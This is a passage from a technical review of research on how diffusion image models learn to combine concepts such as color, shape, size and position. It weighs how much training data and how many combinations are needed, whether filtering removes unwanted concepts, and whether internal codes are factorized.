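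Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, estimated how many training images three versions of Stable Diffusion needed to imitate a person or art style. Training new models with different numbers of images of one person or style would have cost around $10 million, so they compared people and styles that already appeared at different frequencies in the training data. They generated 1,000 images for each, scored how closely these resembled the training images, and looked for the frequency at which resemblance jumped. This threshold was between 200 and 600 images, depending on the model and on whether the concept was a face or an art style. The method assumes that a model learns one painter's style as easily as another's from the same number of images.

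Based on these numbers, the suggestion looks useful for rare concepts but much less useful for common ones. If a dataset has 1,000 pictures of a politician, a filter that catches just over 80% of them leaves fewer than 200. But Verma and colleagues count about 213,000 images in Van Gogh's style, and a filter would have to catch more than 99.9% of those to leave that few. Searching captions is a crude way to filter, since on average only 60% of the images whose captions named a concept showed it.

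A developer would also need to know the threshold for the particular concept, since thresholds differed even between color and shape in the toy experiment. The lower threshold, for trained combinations, is the relevant one because a model that can reproduce an unwanted concept only in those combinations is still a problem.

Okawa and colleagues tested only ordinary conditions. A network trained on too few examples to pass that test might still respond to exaggerated conditions, as happened in the experiments by Park and colleagues. Repeating the frequency experiment with exaggerated conditions would show how far the threshold number of examples falls. Until someone does this, a low number of training examples is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability.

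Complete filtering works, but it can reduce the variety of the images a model draws. In *Pristine Models*, Sundara Rajan, Singh and colleagues (2026) treated 131 dog-related classes in ImageNet as allowed and the other 869 as forbidden. A U-Net trained on all 1,000 classes drew the requested forbidden object 67% of the time, compared with 2% for one trained only on the allowed classes. The restricted network drew the allowed classes almost as accurately (80% against 82%), but its recall, which measures how much of the variety in real images a model reproduces, was lower (0.57 against 0.68).

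The deleted pictures also contain harmless information about lighting, poses and materials. In a small example with handwritten digits, Sundara Rajan and colleagues let thick strokes appear only in the forbidden digits, so deleting those digits would remove every thick stroke from training. They did not test filters that leave some forbidden images behind, the case relevant to Okawa and colleagues' suggestion.

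### Common concepts in only one position

A concept can be common in a dataset but rare in some positions. For example, it may contain thousands of mugs, nearly all on the left of the picture. In *Skews in the Phenomenon Space Hinder Generalization in Text-to-Image Generation*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied this kind of skew by training U-Nets on pictures of two icons, one above the other, with captions such as "a mug is on top of a bowl". They tested the networks on pairs absent from training.

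They describe each dataset with two measures. *Completeness* is the share of concepts that appear in a given position at least once. *Balance* measures how evenly a concept's appearances are divided between positions. With two positions, a concept that appears on top with probability $p$ has a balance of

$$-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

This value is 1 if the concept is on top half the time, 0.47 if it is on top 90% of the time, and 0 if it is always in the same place.

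Captions can be skewed separately from pictures. In "a mug is on top of a bowl" and "a mug is at the bottom of a bowl", the mug is the grammatical subject both times, but it is on top in one picture and at the bottom in the other. When some icons never appeared in one of the two positions in the pictures, accuracy on new pairs never reached 100%, and with few icons it leveled off below 50%. When every icon appeared in both positions but unevenly, accuracy also fell, though training on more icons helped. Skewed captions mostly delayed generalization, a difference that Chang and colleagues attribute to the network's task of modeling pixels.

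Chang and colleagues then trained networks on photographs showing two of 15 objects side by side. When every object appeared on both sides, accuracy on new pairs rose from 10% to 49% as balance rose from 0.73 to 1. Comparable skews in the captions left accuracy between 57% and 67%. The researchers see a consistent trend, but the 10% result is lower than the 19% they got when half the objects never appeared on one side. The full set had only 308 photographs, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The networks' most common error was to draw the right objects in swapped positions.

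Imbalance in how often concepts appear is not always the main obstacle. Jeong and colleagues found that it mattered less than the complexity of the scene. Sethi and colleagues found that the number of distinct combinations mattered more than the number of images.

Liang, Fiete and Liu (2024), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn Semantically Meaningful and Efficient Representations?*, used skewed data to test whether a network learns two concepts separately. Each image showed one blurred spot, with its horizontal position $x$ and vertical position $y$ as the condition. In one dataset the $x$ positions were 0.1 pixels apart and the $y$ positions a full pixel apart. When the spacing was equal in both directions, finer spacing had led to faster learning, so a network that learned the two positions separately should have done better on $x$. Instead, the network was generally more accurate on $y$, and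 its internal representations of $x$ and $y$ improved together. A second dataset, with $y$ positions half a pixel apart, gave similar results. Liang and colleagues take this as a possible sign that the network does not fully separate the two concepts.

The evidence for that is fairly weak. On a canvas 32 pixels wide, the first dataset has about 320 values of $x$ and 32 of $y$. Each $x$ value therefore appears in about 32 images and each $y$ value in about 320, which may be why the network placed the $y$ values better. Accuracy in the two directions could also rise together because the network first has to learn to draw a single spot. Early in training it often drew none or several, and the scoring program then used the center of the whole image, which would usually be wrong in both directions.

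### Labels with the color left out

Park and colleagues asked a leading image generator for a yellow strawberry and got a red one. People rarely write "red strawberry" in a caption, so a model may learn red as part of what "strawberry" means.

To imitate this, they trained networks on red circles, blue circles and red triangles, and masked the word "red" in a growing share of the conditions for red triangles. They then prompted the networks for a blue triangle, with nothing masked. Networks trained without masking produced one. As the masked share rose, the triangles turned purple and then red, and the networks took longer to reach 80% accuracy.

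Masking the word "red" doesn't change the training images, in which every triangle is red, but it changes which part of the condition predicts the color. When the condition includes "red", the network can use the color entry, as it does for circles. When "red" is missing, only "triangle" predicts the color, so the network learns to draw triangles red by default. If the network roughly adds this default to the effect of "blue", it would draw a purple triangle when asked for a blue one.

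Park and colleagues describe the drift with a version of their earlier equation in which the final target moves. Let $z_c$ be color (0 for red, 1 for blue), $z_s$ shape (0 for circle, 1 for triangle) and $\alpha$ the percentage of masked conditions. The output moves downhill on

$$L=\big((1-s\alpha)-z_c\big)^2+(1-z_s)^2,$$

with $s=0.01$. Starting from red, this gives

$$z_c(t)=(1-s\alpha)\big(1-e^{-2t}\big).$$

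The target is fully blue without masking, halfway between blue and red at 50% masking, and fully red at 100%. The equation also reproduces the slower learning with masking, as $z_c$ reaches 0.8 at $t=0.80$ without masking and at $t=1.10$ with 10% masked.

With 20% or more masked, however, $z_c$ never reaches 0.8. The equation underestimates learning here, since two of the five networks trained with 50% masking did learn to draw blue triangles from ordinary conditions. It captures the average drift but not the split between runs. Exaggerated prompts worked on the same networks, which fits the idea of a red default that a strong enough blue could override. Park and colleagues report this test only for 50% masking, so it is unclear whether the ability survives when no red triangle has a color label.

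Classifier-free guidance requires a network that can also generate images without a condition, so researchers usually drop the whole condition from some training images. Park and colleagues dropped 20% of all conditions, and their networks could still generalize. But *Concept-TRAK* (2025) reports that the same practice "severely harms compositional generalization ability" in a diffusion transformer trained on colored shapes, though it gives no figures.

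The two studies used different networks, and what replaces a missing condition may also matter. Park and colleagues used a vector of −1s because a vector of zeros was too close to colors the network could interpret.

### Rules that no label names

Many regularities in images are not labeled. For example, a caption may mention a dog without describing how its legs attach to its body. *How Compositional Generalization and Creativity Improve as Diffusion Models are Trained* calculates how much data a model needs to learn such rules by itself, using sequences of symbols generated by a *probabilistic grammar*. A probabilistic grammar is a set of rules for replacing one symbol with a string of others, each applied with a given probability. In a grammar for English, "noun phrase" might become "the dog" half the time and "a cat" otherwise.

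The study's grammar has $L$ levels, with $v$ possible symbols at each. Each symbol expands into one of $m$ equally likely strings of $s$ symbols from the level below, and no two symbols share a string. After $L$ expansions, the sequence has $s^L$ visible symbols. The network receives only these symbols, with no conditioning input.

A learner can find the hidden symbols because strings that stand for the same symbol occur in the same surroundings. For example, "the dog" and "a cat" both tend to come before "slept". The learner can therefore group strings that have the same correlations with nearby symbols, treat each group as one hidden symbol, and repeat the process one level up.

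These correlations weaken with depth. For a visible symbol and a string that are related only through a hidden symbol $\ell$ levels up, the typical correlation is about $1/\sqrt{v^3m^{\ell+2}}$. Each extra level divides it by $\sqrt m$, because another random choice among $m$ alternatives blurs the connection. In a dataset of $P$ sequences, chance alone produces correlations of about $1/\sqrt{v^2mP}$. The real correlation stands out once it exceeds this noise, which requires

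$$P\sim v\,m^{\ell+1}.$$

The lowest level is an exception. The network simply has to memorize its $vm$ valid strings, so it needs about $vm$ sequences.

Take $v=16$, $m=4$, $s=2$ and $L=4$ as an illustration. Ignoring constant factors, the requirements are:

| Level of the rule | Training sequences needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 64 |
| 2 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 4,096 |
| 4 | 16,384 |

This grammar can produce about 17 billion different sequences, so a network could learn all its rules from roughly one in a million of them. With too little data to learn the deeper levels, it would produce sequences that are correct locally but don't fit together as a whole.

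The researchers tested the law by training U-Nets on datasets of different sizes and checking which rules the generated sequences obeyed. In two-level grammars, the amount of data needed to satisfy the top-level rules half the time grew roughly as $m^3$, as predicted. The data needed by a simple clustering algorithm based on the same correlations grew at the same rate. This match alone doesn't prove that the network uses these correlations, but its internal layers also stopped distinguishing between alternatives for a symbol at about the point when it began to obey the rules one level up.

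A diffusion model trained on web text likewise generated text that stayed coherent over longer distances as it saw more data. This supports the predicted order but can't test the exponent, because nobody knows the value of $m$ for English or for photographs. The law also doesn't predict the thresholds for color and shape in Okawa and colleagues' experiment, where the condition specifies each concept, so the network doesn't have to discover it from correlations.

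## How many combinations the training data must cover

A network trained on thousands of blue objects can still be unable to draw a blue triangle if all of those objects are circles. The number of different combinations can therefore matter as much as the number of images. In the simplest case, the network trained by Okawa and colleagues learned to draw all eight combinations on the cube from just four, the large red circle and its three neighbors. When they changed one of the four, the network could no longer draw all eight.

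### Four combinations that fail

The small blue triangle replaced the small red circle, so the training set consisted of the large red circle, the large red triangle, the large blue circle and the small blue triangle. (The paper again describes the blue circle as small, but the code makes it large.) All small objects in the training set were now triangles, and when the condition specified a small red or small blue circle, the network drew a small triangle.

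Concept distance doesn't predict this failure. All four held-out combinations are at distance 1 from the training set, whereas the small blue triangle is at distance 2 from the standard set, and the network still learned to draw it. *Compositional Generalization from First Principles* (2023) calls a test compositional only if every component in it also occurred in training, a condition known as compositional support. Both training sets contain every value and so meet this condition, so compositional support does not guarantee success.

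In the new set, no two combinations differ only in size, and "small" always comes with "blue" and "triangle". The correct rule is to draw a triangle whenever the shape entry is "triangle". But drawing one whenever the shape entry is "triangle" or the size entry is "small" also produces the right shape for all four training combinations, so the training loss can't distinguish between the two rules.

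If each entry made a fixed contribution to the image, whatever the other entries were, the four training combinations would determine every contribution. The network would then learn the correct rule, and even a linear network like the ones in the copying task would get the small circles right. The diffusion network evidently doesn't combine entries this way. One likely reason is that once the shape entry has produced a triangle, any added influence toward "triangle" from the size entry leaves the image unchanged, so training doesn't remove that influence.

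In *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024) analyze related errors in kernel models, which respond to a new input according to its similarity to the training inputs. If similarity depends only on how many values two inputs share, the response is a sum of contributions from each value and each partial combination that occurred in training. Biased training data can then lead the model to attribute part of the effect of "triangle" to "small", a problem they call shortcut bias.

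In a simple example, each shared value doubles the similarity, and −1 stands for a circle and +1 for a triangle. A kernel model that fits the four combinations exactly gives the small blue circle a score of −0.13, compared with −0.75 after training on the standard set. The correlation removes most of the evidence for a circle, but the score is still closer to a circle than to a triangle, so this explains only part of the failure.

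Mirrored training sets complicate the explanation further. One mirrored version of the failing set worked, but another failed, and so did one mirrored version of the standard set. In every failure the network drew triangles for both small circles, which suggests that small objects had appeared only as triangles in training. But in the standard set small objects appear only as circles, and the network could still draw small triangles. The correlation between size and shape is equally strong in both cases, so it can't be the whole cause. Okawa and colleagues describe a bias toward triangles for small objects but don't explain it. They also report no repeated runs on these sets, so chance may have played a part.

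They then tried to repair the network by fine-tuning it with one more combination. Adding the large blue triangle did not help, even at the original learning rate, and the network kept drawing small triangles in place of small circles. This isn't surprising, because that combination provides no information about small circles and fits the wrong rule as well as the right one.

Adding a small circle, either red or blue, provides the missing information. But fine-tuning on the new combination overwrote what the network had learned about the others, including the shape and color of the large blue triangle. This is stronger evidence against fine-tuning, though the result may depend on the mix of old and new images, which the paper doesn't report. Training a new network on all five combinations would show whether the problem lies in the data or in correcting a network that has already learned the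 wrong rule.

### More combinations or more images

Sethi and colleagues built the Visual Generative Lab, a framework for training diffusion models on drawings with exact labels, to study coverage more systematically. Its standard network is a small diffusion transformer with about 22 million parameters. The images are 64 by 64 pixels, and a program scores them with fixed rules.

The main coverage experiment used four shapes and eight colors, which gives 32 combinations. The researchers trained networks on 8, 16 or 24 of these (25%, 50% or 75% coverage), with 5,000, 10,000 or 15,000 images divided equally among the combinations. The number of images per combination therefore ranged from about 208 (24 combinations, 5,000 images) to 1,875 (8 combinations, 15,000 images).

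At each dataset size, accuracy on held-out combinations rose with coverage. An image counted as correct only if both its shape and color were right. At 10,000 images and 75% coverage, the networks drew every held-out combination correctly with all three random seeds. Adding more images of the same combinations did not consistently improve accuracy, even though training ran for a fixed number of passes through the data, which gave the largest datasets three times as many training steps as the smallest.

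This result may depend on how similar the images of each combination were. The object's size and position were fixed, so mainly the background, noise and slight shifts in color varied. Extra images are likely to be more useful when they show something new. Jeong and colleagues found that, in scenes with several objects, accuracy on held-out combinations did improve with dataset size, although it still fell as they withheld more diagonals.

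### Counting partners

A percentage hides how many different partners each value has. Sethi and colleagues therefore define $k$ as the average number of colors that appear with each shape in training:

$$k=\text{coverage}\times\text{number of colors}.$$

With eight colors, $k$ is 2 at 25% coverage and 6 at 75%. To separate the effect of $k$ from that of coverage, they also trained networks with 16 colors, eight shapes or both, always on about 15,000 images. In the table below, the ± figures are standard deviations over three seeds. The "minimum to link" column, explained below, is not from their study.

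| Shapes × colors | Coverage | $k$ | Training combinations | Minimum to link | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 8 | 25% | 2 | 8 | 11 | 38.4 ± 38.4% |
| 8 × 8 | 25% | 2 | 16 | 15 | 42.0 ± 25.2% |
| 4 × 16 | 25% | 4 | 16 | 19 | 59.1 ± 1.9% |
| 4 × 8 | 50% | 4 | 16 | 11 | 89.6 ± 18.0% |
| 8 × 16 | 25% | 4 | 32 | 23 | 100% (one seed) |
| 8 × 8 | 50% | 4 | 32 | 15 | 100 ± 0% |
| Six other settings | 50–75% | 6–12 | 24–96 | 11–23 | 100% |

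Accuracy is near 40% at $k=2$, between 59% and 100% at $k=4$, and 100% from $k=6$ upward. Coverage alone predicts accuracy less well, since accuracy at 25% coverage ranges from 38% to 100%. But the evidence for $k$ itself is limited. Across the 12 settings, the logarithm of $k$ accounts for 62% of the variation in accuracy and the logarithm of the total number of combinations for 60%, which is too close to show which is the better predictor. Accuracy also varies with the seed. With four shapes, eight colors and 50% coverage, two networks reached 100% and the third only 68.8%.

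The number of shapes per color may matter too. With four shapes and eight colors, 25% coverage means eight training combinations. Each color has to appear at least once, so each appears with exactly one shape. Red objects might always be circles and blue objects always squares. A network could then ignore the shape entry without making any training errors, which is the same kind of ambiguity as when small objects are always triangles. The setting with four shapes and 16 colors has the same problem and by far the lowest accuracy of the settings with $k=4$.

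A simple count shows how many combinations would remove the ambiguity for a network that adds up the effects of shape and color. Draw a dot for every shape and every color, and connect two dots if that shape and color appear together in training. The network can compare the effects of two values only if a path of connections links them. Linking $S$ shapes and $C$ colors requires at least

$$S+C-1$$

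combinations. For four shapes and eight colors the minimum is 11, so eight combinations cannot be enough. The three settings with the lowest accuracy have fewer combinations than this minimum or only one more. All the others have at least 39% more than the minimum and reach about 90% or higher.

The match is suggestive, but it comes from only 12 settings, and nobody has tested it directly. Researchers could test it by training one group of networks on 11 combinations that link all the values and another on 11 that don't. Linking the values is probably not sufficient, because the four combinations in the failing set also determine every contribution under a purely additive rule, yet the diffusion network got the small circles wrong.

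Sethi and colleagues conclude that which combinations are held out matters less than how many. They randomly chose 16 of the 32 combinations five times and trained one network on each set. Four networks reached 100% and one reached 87.5%, a smaller range than among networks trained on the same set with different seeds.

This conclusion holds when the training combinations are chosen at random, which rarely produces a systematic gap. In the icon experiments by Chang and colleagues, coverage predicted accuracy poorly. Some balanced datasets with low coverage led to perfect generalization, while skewed datasets with much higher coverage did worse. Web captions are more likely to have systematic gaps than randomly chosen combinations are.

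### Easy and difficult pairs

Some concepts are much easier to combine than others. Sethi and colleagues trained separate networks for eight pairs of concepts, with six seeds each. For each pair, the table gives accuracy on held-out combinations for whichever concept scored lower at 75% coverage, or at 25% if the two tied at 75%.

| Pair | Concept scored | 25% coverage | 50% coverage | 75% coverage |
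|---|---|---|---|---|
| Color and position | Color | 97.4 ± 3.8% | 100 ± 0% | 100 ± 0% |
| Color and shape | Shape | 93.2 ± 14.9% | 98.0 ± 3.1% | 100 ± 0% |
| Position and size | Size | 46.3 ± 8.8% | 96.0 ± 3.9% | 99.7 ± 0.6% |
| Position and shape | Shape | 12.9 ± 8.0% | 54.6 ± 18.4% | 100 ± 0% |
| Position and rotation | Rotation | 5.6 ± 6.4% | 73.8 ± 28.8% | 100 ± 0% |
| Color and count | Count | 38.2 ± 42.2% | 37.7 ± 3.5% | 97.4 ± 6.5% |
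| Size and shape | Size | 26.2 ± 19.1% | 50.5 ± 10.5% | 72.3 ± 12.9% |
| Shape and count | Shape | 13.3 ± 11.4% | 13.7 ± 10.6% | 10.0 ± 14.2% |

These figures aren't comparable with those from the partner-count experiment, because each concept was scored separately and the coverage levels are nominal. For color and shape, "25%" means 11 of the 32 combinations here, but 8 in the other experiment. Each combination also had a fixed number of images, so higher coverage meant more data and more training steps. The fixed-budget experiment is therefore better evidence for the effect of coverage alone.

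Size and shape are hard to combine, probably because the same size setting produces a different area for each shape. At a setting of 10 pixels, a square covers 400 pixels, a circle 314, a diamond 200 and a triangle 173. The network therefore can't learn one area for each setting and apply it to every shape. Many of its errors are small, however. At 75% coverage, two-thirds of the size errors were triangles with a setting of 12 pixels that came out about 8% too large, slightly over the scoring rule's limit of about 5%.

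When the network had to combine shape and count, neither concept improved with coverage. Count accuracy was 69.6% at 25% coverage, 83.7% at 50% and 46.4% at 75%. In 79% of the samples at 75% coverage, neighboring objects merged into a blob that matched no shape. The network drew its training combinations perfectly, so it could keep objects apart in those cases.

Higher coverage may still help this pair. Four shapes and three counts make only 12 combinations. Adding the missing values raised the nominal 25% coverage to 50% and the nominal 50% to 58%, so the experiment compared roughly six, seven and nine combinations. It did not test low coverage, and the highest level left very few combinations to test.

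### Why four combinations can be enough

The four combinations that sufficed on the cube are half of the eight possible, so that success conflicts less with these results than it seems to. The experiments by Park and colleagues with three of four combinations have 75% coverage. As the number of values per concept grows, more combinations are needed, but they make up a smaller share of the total. By the linking count, two concepts with two values each need three of four combinations, whereas two concepts with ten values each need 19 of 100.

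That minimum applies to a network whose internal code is already additive, with one part for each concept. The code for a blue triangle then equals the code for a blue circle plus the difference between the codes for a red triangle and a red circle. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, prove a similar result for image classifiers. If the code is additive and its parts are sufficiently independent, two combinations for each value of a concept are enough to classify every other combination correctly.

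When Uselis and colleagues trained classifiers from scratch, a strongly additive code appeared only after training on more than about 75% of the combinations. At that level, accuracy on unseen combinations exceeded 90% on most of their datasets. A network that already has an additive code can generalize from few combinations, but it may need many to develop that code. Diffusion models may face the same problem, but this is a conjecture, because these networks recognized images instead of generating them.

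More images of the same combinations did not help the classifiers much either. When each concept had three values and each value appeared with only one partner, quadrupling the number of images still left accuracy 60 to 80 percentage points lower on unseen combinations than on familiar ones. But in that setup, no number of images would be enough to determine which label referred to which property.

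Continuous variation probably also makes the cube easier, as Jeong and colleagues suspect. Okawa and colleagues drew sizes and colors from ranges, so "red" covered many shades. Farid and colleagues tested part of this idea by training a diffusion transformer on the same four combinations, with 1,500 images of each. The network learned all the held-out combinations when the condition gave the exact hue and size, but failed on some of them when the labels had only two values per concept.

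Exact values can't be necessary, since Okawa and colleagues succeeded with two-valued labels. But they may help by letting the network compare objects that share a label. For example, given exact sizes, the network can learn the effect of changing only size from large circles alone. If this is why exact values help, they should also help with the training set in which small objects are always triangles, but no one has tried this.

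Too little training is less likely to explain the failure at low coverage. On the cube, the last combination appeared after about 40 passes through 5,000 images, while Sethi and colleagues trained for hundreds of passes. But they report only final accuracy for the held-out combinations, so it is unclear whether the networks with $k=2$ had stopped improving or were still learning slowly.

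## What the model represents inside

In *How Diffusion Models Learn to Factorize and Compose*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested whether a diffusion model's internal representation is an additive code, a sum of separate parts, one for each concept. The images had only two concepts, horizontal position $x$ and vertical position $y$, as in the group's experiments with skewed data.

The images are 32 by 32 pixels, dark on white. At pixel $(u,v)$, let $g_x=e^{-(u-x)^2/4\sigma^2}$ be the darkness of a blurred vertical stripe at $x$, and $g_y=e^{-(v-y)^2/4\sigma^2}$ that of a horizontal stripe at $y$. One type of image adds the two stripes to show them crossing, with darkness $\tfrac12(g_x+g_y)$. The other multiplies them, which leaves a single spot where they would cross, with darkness $g_x\,g_y$. The condition supplies $x$ and $y$ as separate vectors, each of which changes smoothly with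 position.

### Coupled and factorized codes

Suppose there are $K$ concepts with $N$ values each. A *coupled* code stores every combination separately, so the network needs about $N^K$ examples. A *factorized* code stores each concept in its own directions and might need only about $KN$. With 32 values per concept, a factorized code might therefore need about 64 examples instead of 1,024 for two concepts, and 96 instead of 32,768 for three.

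On ordinary images, both codes for position can look like a flat sheet. Liang and colleagues therefore joined opposite edges of the canvas, so that a spot leaving on the right reappears on the left. Each coordinate then runs around a circle, and all positions together form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. With $x$ and $y$ written as angles, a factorized code is a *Clifford torus*,

$$(\cos x,\ \sin x,\ \cos y,\ \sin y),$$

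which needs four dimensions. Changing $x$ affects only the first two numbers, whatever $y$ is. The familiar doughnut fits into three dimensions:

$$\big((R+r\cos y)\cos x,\ (R+r\cos y)\sin x,\ r\sin y\big).$$

Here the size of the $x$ circle depends on $y$, so the coordinates are entangled.

The researchers recorded activations in one layer of a trained U-Net. A topological analysis found a torus, but this kind of analysis can't distinguish between the two versions of the torus. They also computed the effective dimension $(\sum\lambda_i)^2/\sum\lambda_i^2$, where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal component. The effective dimension rose during training, then settled at about 7. The four strongest components formed two circles, as on a Clifford torus.

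For a finer test, they held one coordinate fixed and swept the other, which traces a ring, and then fitted a plane to each ring.

| Rings compared | Clifford torus | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| One with $x$ fixed, one with $y$ fixed | Orthogonal | Mostly orthogonal |
| Two with $x$ fixed at different values | Parallel | Nearly orthogonal |
| Two with $y$ fixed at different values | Parallel | Nearly orthogonal |

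Liang and colleagues call this code "hyper-factorized". In their reading, the network represents $x$ separately from $y$ and also represents different values of $x$ almost as separate categories, with some overlap between neighboring values.

But a coupled code would produce much the same pattern. In a network with one unit for every position on the canvas, the ring for $x=5$ would use the units in column 5 and the ring for $x=20$ those in column 20, so their planes would be orthogonal. A column and a row share only one unit, so their planes would be nearly orthogonal too. A strictly additive code would make the planes for all values of $x$ parallel, even if it represented positions as categories, because sweeping $y$ would add the same vectors at every $x$.

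The spot images are roughly such a coupled code, since each pixel responds only to nearby spots. Their four strongest components also form two circles. The images have an effective dimension of about 80, so the network's code is more compact, but blurring the images would also lower that number. A more decisive test would measure how much of the variation in the activations depends on $x$ alone, on $y$ alone, and on the particular combination of the two.

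### Three training sets

The generated images provide better evidence. Liang and colleagues trained three networks to draw crossing stripes and tested them on positions between 13 and 19, a gap about as wide as a stripe.

| Training images | Result inside the gap |
|---|---|
| Crossing stripes, except where $x$ or $y$ is between 13 and 19 | Seen coordinate right, withheld coordinate mostly wrong |
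| Single stripes at all positions, no crossings | Usually only one of the two stripes |
| Both sets together | Both coordinates right |

When only $x$ was in the gap, the first network still placed the horizontal stripe correctly but misplaced the vertical one. When both coordinates were in the gap, it got both wrong. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model can compose but not interpolate. This experiment is weak evidence for composition, because every pair of seen positions was in the training data. It shows only that the network can still handle a familiar $y$ when $x$ is unfamiliar. Interpolation accuracy fell gradually as the gap widened, and Sethi and colleagues measured 97.4% accuracy between closely spaced training positions.

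The second network had seen stripes in every position but never two together, and it did not learn to combine them. To make a single stripe, the researchers moved the other one off the visible canvas, so the condition always contained two positions. To draw two visible stripes, the network therefore had to respond to an unfamiliar pair of positions and produce an unfamiliar kind of picture.

The third network is the real test of compositional generalization. Its training data included single stripes at every position in the gap but no crossings there, and the network still drew those crossings accurately. It needed very few examples of crossings elsewhere to learn this. In another run, the only crossings in the training data were partly visible ones along the edge of the canvas, and the network was at least as accurate.

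Spots are harder because the network has to keep only the place where two stripes would meet. After training on spots outside the gap and single stripes everywhere, a network placed up to 70% of the withheld spots correctly. Accuracy was similar when the researchers kept only 20% of the training spots.

They then varied the canvas width $N$, withheld a central square containing 20% of the spots, and measured how many training images the network needed to reach 60% accuracy. This number grew in proportion to $N^2$ with spots alone, but in proportion to $N$ when single stripes were added. With the stripes, doubling the width therefore doubled the data needed instead of quadrupling it.

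The paper describes this as an exponential gain, but the measured improvement is from quadratic to linear. An exponential gain would appear only as the number of concepts grows, and every experiment used two. A stripe can show a horizontal position without a definite vertical one, but it is unclear how to isolate other concepts. For example, no picture can show a size without showing an object.

Networks trained without single stripes could also fill in some missing combinations. Accuracy on spots fell slowly as the withheld square grew if the square was in the center, but quickly if it was in a corner. Accuracy on crossing stripes stayed fairly high in both places. A central square has training positions on all sides, so some of the success with spots may come from nearby examples rather than from combining separate knowledge of $x$ and $y$.

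### How a map of positions forms

In their earlier workshop paper, Liang and colleagues tracked the model's internal representation during training by projecting its activations to three dimensions, and they saw three phases.

| Phase | Arrangement of the activations | Typical image |
|---|---|---|
| A | No clear structure | No spot, a misplaced spot, or several spots |
| B | Roughly a two-dimensional sheet, with positions out of order | One spot in the wrong place |
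| C | An ordered sheet | One spot in the right place |

During phase B, the spots gradually moved closer to their targets. The code and the images improved together, but the experiment did not intervene on the code, so the correlation doesn't show that one caused the other.

The later paper uses percolation theory to explain why an ordered map might require a minimum amount of data. Suppose someone scatters disks at random over a table. At low density, overlapping disks form small, separate groups. Above a critical density, one connected group spreads over most of the table, and this transition is sharper on larger tables. Liang and colleagues treat each training image as a disk. Two overlapping spots are evidence that their positions are close, and a chain of overlaps relates distant positions. Below the critical density, no chain connects the separate groups, so the network can't learn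 how the groups are positioned relative to one another.

To test this, they kept different shares of 1,024 grid positions and varied the width $\sigma$ of the spots. They gave every network the same number of training batches. For two spots a distance $\Delta$ apart, their measure of overlap is approximately

$$e^{-\Delta^2/16\sigma^2},$$

if the effect of pixels is ignored. They counted spots as connected when the overlap exceeded 0.005, which means a distance of up to about $9.2\,\sigma$. Spots with $\sigma=1$ connect across 9 pixels, while spots with $\sigma=0.3$ connect across fewer than 3. With $\sigma=0.1$, the limit is 0.9 pixels, less than the spacing of the grid, so these spots never connect.

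As predicted, networks generally needed more training positions when the spots were narrower. But they learned spots with $\sigma=0.1$ once the training set contained 80% or 90% of the positions, which should be impossible according to the simulation. Liang and colleagues suggest that this happens because the noise added in training makes the spots effectively wider. They chose the threshold of 0.005 because it best matched the experiments, so the simulation did not predict the critical density in advance. For intermediate widths, results varied a lot between training runs.

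The workshop paper found no strong relation between spot width and performance. Its networks trained on complete grids, so gaps in the data could not isolate a group of positions, but the result suggests that overlap is not essential. The condition also carries information about which positions are close, since nearby positions have similar vectors. Shuffling the position labels would remove this information and show how much the network can learn from overlap alone.

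The percolation account also describes a threshold in the amount of data, not in training time. The connections within a fixed dataset don't change during training, so percolation doesn't explain why the ability to draw a small blue triangle appears suddenly after many passes through the same images. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024) applies similar mathematics to transformers trained on a formal language. It predicts that the point at which they begin to follow the rules for which words can go together scales with the square root of the product of the sizes of two sets linked by the data.

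### Does a factorized code cause generalization?

Montero and colleagues had found factorized codes insufficient for the harder cases, and this held even when they fed perfectly factorized codes directly into their networks. *Lost in Latent Space* examined networks that encode an image and then redraw it, and traced part of the problem to the encoding. When the training images never showed squares on the right side, the networks typically redrew such squares in the correct position but as another shape. The encoder had placed the unfamiliar squares among the codes for familiar images.

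Xu, Niethammer and Raffel (2022), in *Compositional Generalization in Unsupervised Compositional Representation Learning*, tested learned representations by training simple classifiers and regressions on them with few labels. Standard factorization scores did not predict accuracy on unseen combinations, and stronger pressure to factorize the representation lowered accuracy. Layers before or after the one meant to be factorized often gave better results. *Vector-based Representation is the Key* (2023) objected that such negative results came from variational autoencoders that store each property in a single number, and asked whether another type of model could do better.

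A follow-up from the group that ran the stripe experiments weakens this objection. In *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025) supplied a factorized code so that the model did not have to learn one. They trained ordinary image decoders, not diffusion models, to draw a spot from separate inputs for $x$ and $y$. The training data left out a square region of positions but included every value of $x$ and of $y$.

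The decoders largely failed inside the square with every input format tested, usually drawing several spots instead of one where the coordinates met. Their output for a withheld pair $(x,y)$ was close to the sum of two responses, one to $x$ with an averaged $y$ and the other to $y$ with an averaged $x$. In effect, they overlaid training images that matched one coordinate or the other.

The researchers also traced how the separation between $x$ and $y$ broke down inside the decoder. Let $j_x$ and $j_y$ be the changes in a layer's activations caused by a small step in $x$ or $y$. Their measure of factorization is

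$$1-\frac{|j_x\cdot j_y|}{\lVert j_x\rVert^2+\lVert j_y\rVert^2},$$

which is 1 when the two changes are orthogonal and 0.5 when they are identical. It declined through the layers, so later processing partly mixed inputs that had started out separate.

Two changes prevented the failure. One gave each value of $x$ and $y$ its own two-dimensional pattern and penalized complicated patterns, which pushed them toward stripes. The other added pictures of single stripes to the training data. Both made the network turn each coordinate into a layout of pixels before combining the two. When the training data included stripes, the number of images needed for 90% accuracy grew in proportion to $N$, compared with roughly $N^3$ for spots alone.

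The 2024 paper credited stripes with helping the network form a factorized code, but Liang and colleagues now argue that stripes help by teaching the network to draw each coordinate separately. A factorized input is clearly not sufficient for these decoders. Their explanation is less certain for the diffusion model, because after training only on single stripes, the decoder could draw crossings but the diffusion model could not. This may be because a decoder can add two stripes, while a diffusion model learns to turn noise into images like those in its training set, which all contained one stripe.

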